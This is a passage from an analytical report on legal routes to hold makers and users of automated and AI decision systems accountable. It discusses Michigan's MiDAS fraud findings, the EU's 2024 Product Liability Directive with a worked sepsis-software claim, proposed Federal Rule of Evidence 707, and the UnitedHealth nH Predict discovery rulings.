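After lawsuits and complaints, the agency's staff decided the cases again by hand. In the first batch of 22,427 automated decisions, they found no fraud in 93%. The full review, which the agency completed in 2017, gave these results:

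| How the agency first found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The reviewers applied the legal definition of fraud to each person's file and compared the results with the original decisions, which they could do without the source code. This method can establish how often a system is wrong even if nobody can explain how it works. The first batch alone would have given too high an error rate, because it contained only decisions made by software and covered only some of those.

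Nearly half of the findings in the second row were still wrong, so human involvement wasn't enough. The lower rate in that row doesn't prove that people corrected half of the software's mistakes, since staff may have handled different kinds of case.

The claimants in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency argued that Michigan had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to respond, so they didn't have to prove which line of code had failed. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit for suing ran from the date the state took the money, not from the date of the fraud notice. In 2022 it held by four votes to three that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

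### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes it easier for injured people in the EU to prove their claims. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

The new directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or on a remote server. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

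A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Two articles make this easier:

- **Disclosure (Article 9).** If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.
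- **Presumption of a defect (Article 10).** The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- **Presumption of a causal link (Article 10).** The court must presume a causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
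- **Excessive difficulty (Article 10).** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever the claimant has shown to be likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help someone accused of fraud by a system like MiDAS unless they also suffered a harm it does cover, such as a diagnosed mental illness. It normally applies to the manufacturer, not to a hospital or agency that uses the product. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove claims against users of AI as well, but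 withdrew it in 2025.

### A claim under the directive, step by step

Suppose the provider first sold the program in January 2029, and an EU hospital treated the sepsis patient that March. She sues the provider.

She first has to show that the directive applies, by establishing that the program is software, that the provider sold it after the start date, and that she suffered a physical injury. She then asks the court to order the provider to disclose its log, its test results and its documents on units. Her medical records contain a lactate of 4.0 and a green score of 12, followed by septic shock the next morning. An expert states that 12 is implausible for someone with those results. That should make her claim plausible, and the court orders the disclosure.

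How she proves the defect depends on the log:

| What happened to the log | Effect on her claim |
|---|---|
| The provider discloses it | She can point to the 0.44 and prove the defect directly |
| The provider has it but defies the order | The court must presume a defect |
| The program never had a logging function | The court can presume a defect, because the AI Act would require the function by then; the directive's preamble gives this example |
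| The provider deleted it after six months, as the AI Act may allow | No automatic presumption, because a court can order the disclosure only of evidence that the defendant still has |
| Only the hospital has it | She has to get it under national procedure, because Article 9 applies to the defendant |

The fourth row is her main problem. The directive gives her three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The log could be gone before that period ends. She would then have to argue that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely. Her expert could support this by entering 4.0 in each of the two units and showing that the program accepts both without a warning but returns very different scores.

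The test is whether the program was as safe as people are entitled to expect. The provider may argue that the program met its specification because the manual told hospitals to send only milligrams, but a court could still find that a medical program should reject or question a value in the wrong unit.

Once she has established the defect, the court would probably presume the causal link, since late treatment of sepsis is a typical result of a falsely low score. The provider could then try to rebut that presumption by showing that the score failed the but-for test, for instance because the doctor signed the discharge before opening the score. It would need the hospital's access log to prove this, so a missing log hurts the provider at this stage. If the doctor was careless too, the provider still owes her the full amount but may recover part of it from the hospital.

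No court has yet applied these rules, and the directive does not define "excessively difficult" or "likely". Judges in different countries may therefore treat the same missing log differently.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In the United States, the equivalent debate is about when a party may use an AI system's output as evidence. An expert witness who relies on AI must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. In an abstract published in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

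Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to evidence produced by AI systems. The federal judiciary's advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After the comments, the committee rewrote the draft to cover evidence produced by "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, as Furman (2026) reports in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The new text requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof would be enough, such as convincing validation tests.

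Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether outsiders have tested the system in similar circumstances. If nobody can explain how the system reached its output, the judge should usually exclude the output, unless an expert can show that the system has a low error rate. The party relying on the output would have to show that it is reliable, which is close to the opposite of the British presumption.

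The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, objected that the first draft would encourage parties to offer unreliable AI evidence without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the legal scholar Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right about the current rules, and the revised draft partly addresses the foundation's concern by normally requiring an expert. Bellin would instead apply hearsay law, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. The committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't fit, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

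Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it and to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

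### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A pending case in Minnesota shows how far a claimant can get under ordinary disclosure rules. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care. The remaining claims are for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions.

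UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has a "faulty premise" because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) has a section on how the company's care coordinators use the program, so the dispute is mainly about how much that use affected the decisions.

The magistrate judge left that question for later and ruled in March 2026 on which records the plaintiffs may see. US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) divides them as follows:

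| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| The names of the people who developed it | Most employees' disciplinary records |
| Relevant policies and training since 2017, two years before it came into use | Policies for types of facility that don't use it |
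| Expected savings on care after a hospital stay | The company's overall revenue and profits |
| Pay, appraisals and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who recommend care | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Records of its AI Review Board and of relevant government investigations | Documents on compliance with medical standards in general |

The records of pay and discipline may be the most useful. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate. If the documents confirm this, a doctor's signature would be weak evidence of independent judgement. The older policies make it possible to compare decisions before and after nH Predict. A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the change, although other policies may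 have changed at the same time.

The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal a denial, and that more than 90% of those appeals succeed. These figures barely narrow down the error rate. Out of 1,000 denials, two patients would appeal and on average 1.8 would win. Nobody has rechecked the other 998, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%. Independent doctors could estimate it by deciding a sample of cases again, as Michigan's staff did. With 400 randomly chosen denials, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points.

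The judge gave UnitedHealth until 29 April to hand over tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*). In September the judge extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026, *Scheduling Order*). Nearly three years after the families sued, the two sides were still preparing evidence on whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected patients.

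### Trade secrets and unfounded claims

Developers argue that their code, training data and thresholds are valuable because competitors don't have them, and that a leak could help people cheat the system. Courts can reduce the risk of a leak by letting only named experts examine the material and requiring them to keep it confidential. A New Jersey appeals court ordered this kind of access in 2021 for TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples.

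Access to a program's code can reveal problems that summaries omit. In 2016 a federal judge gave a defence expert the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, New York City's own DNA program. The expert found that the program discarded data in certain circumstances, which the laboratory had not made clear. The laboratory maintained that its results were sound.

However, many claimants don't need the code. The Michigan reviewers worked from case files, and an expert can test the sepsis program by changing one value. In Minnesota, the judge let UnitedHealth withhold the source code because it was irrelevant to the contract claims, not because it was secret. Courts can often avoid the conflict by asking for a working copy of the system, or for its records of the disputed case, before asking for the code.

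The second argument is that a lawyer can demand ten years of documents in one sentence, and an innocent company may settle to avoid the cost of searching for them. US courts therefore forbid "fishing expeditions" and require the claimant to show that the documents are relevant, while the EU directive requires a plausible claim first. These limits seem to have some effect, since the judge in the Minnesota case cut back most of the plaintiffs' requests.

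Companies also object that under a presumption they may have to pay for harm their product didn't cause, merely because nobody can tell what happened. This is a real drawback of the EU rules, and it is hardest to justify when the hospital controlled the missing records. The objection is weaker when the provider decided what the system would record, because the provider could have kept the evidence cheaply and the patient had no way to keep it. Without a presumption, the patient would bear the loss caused by the missing evidence.

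### Insurers' claims investigations

Insurers may make companies keep better records before any court does. A company that wants its insurer to pay for harm caused by an AI system has to explain what happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. It also proposes panels of approved technical investigators and a shared database of incidents. A hospital would have good reason to keep its logs longer than six months if it knew that failing to reconstruct a case could leave it to pay for the injury itself.

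These are proposals, and several of the people who wrote them work for insurers or for a company that specialises in insuring AI. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that most AI risk now falls under general policies that neither mention nor price it, so insurers have had little reason to ask for logs in advance. Some insurers are beginning to exclude AI losses instead. An exclusion removes the insurer's reason to investigate and may leave an injured person suing a company that can't pay.

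An insurer's report would also belong to the insurer or the company it insures. The insurer may be looking for a reason to refuse payment, and the company's lawyers may try to keep the report confidential. The injured person would benefit mainly from the underlying logs, which a court could order the company to disclose if the insurer had required it to keep them.
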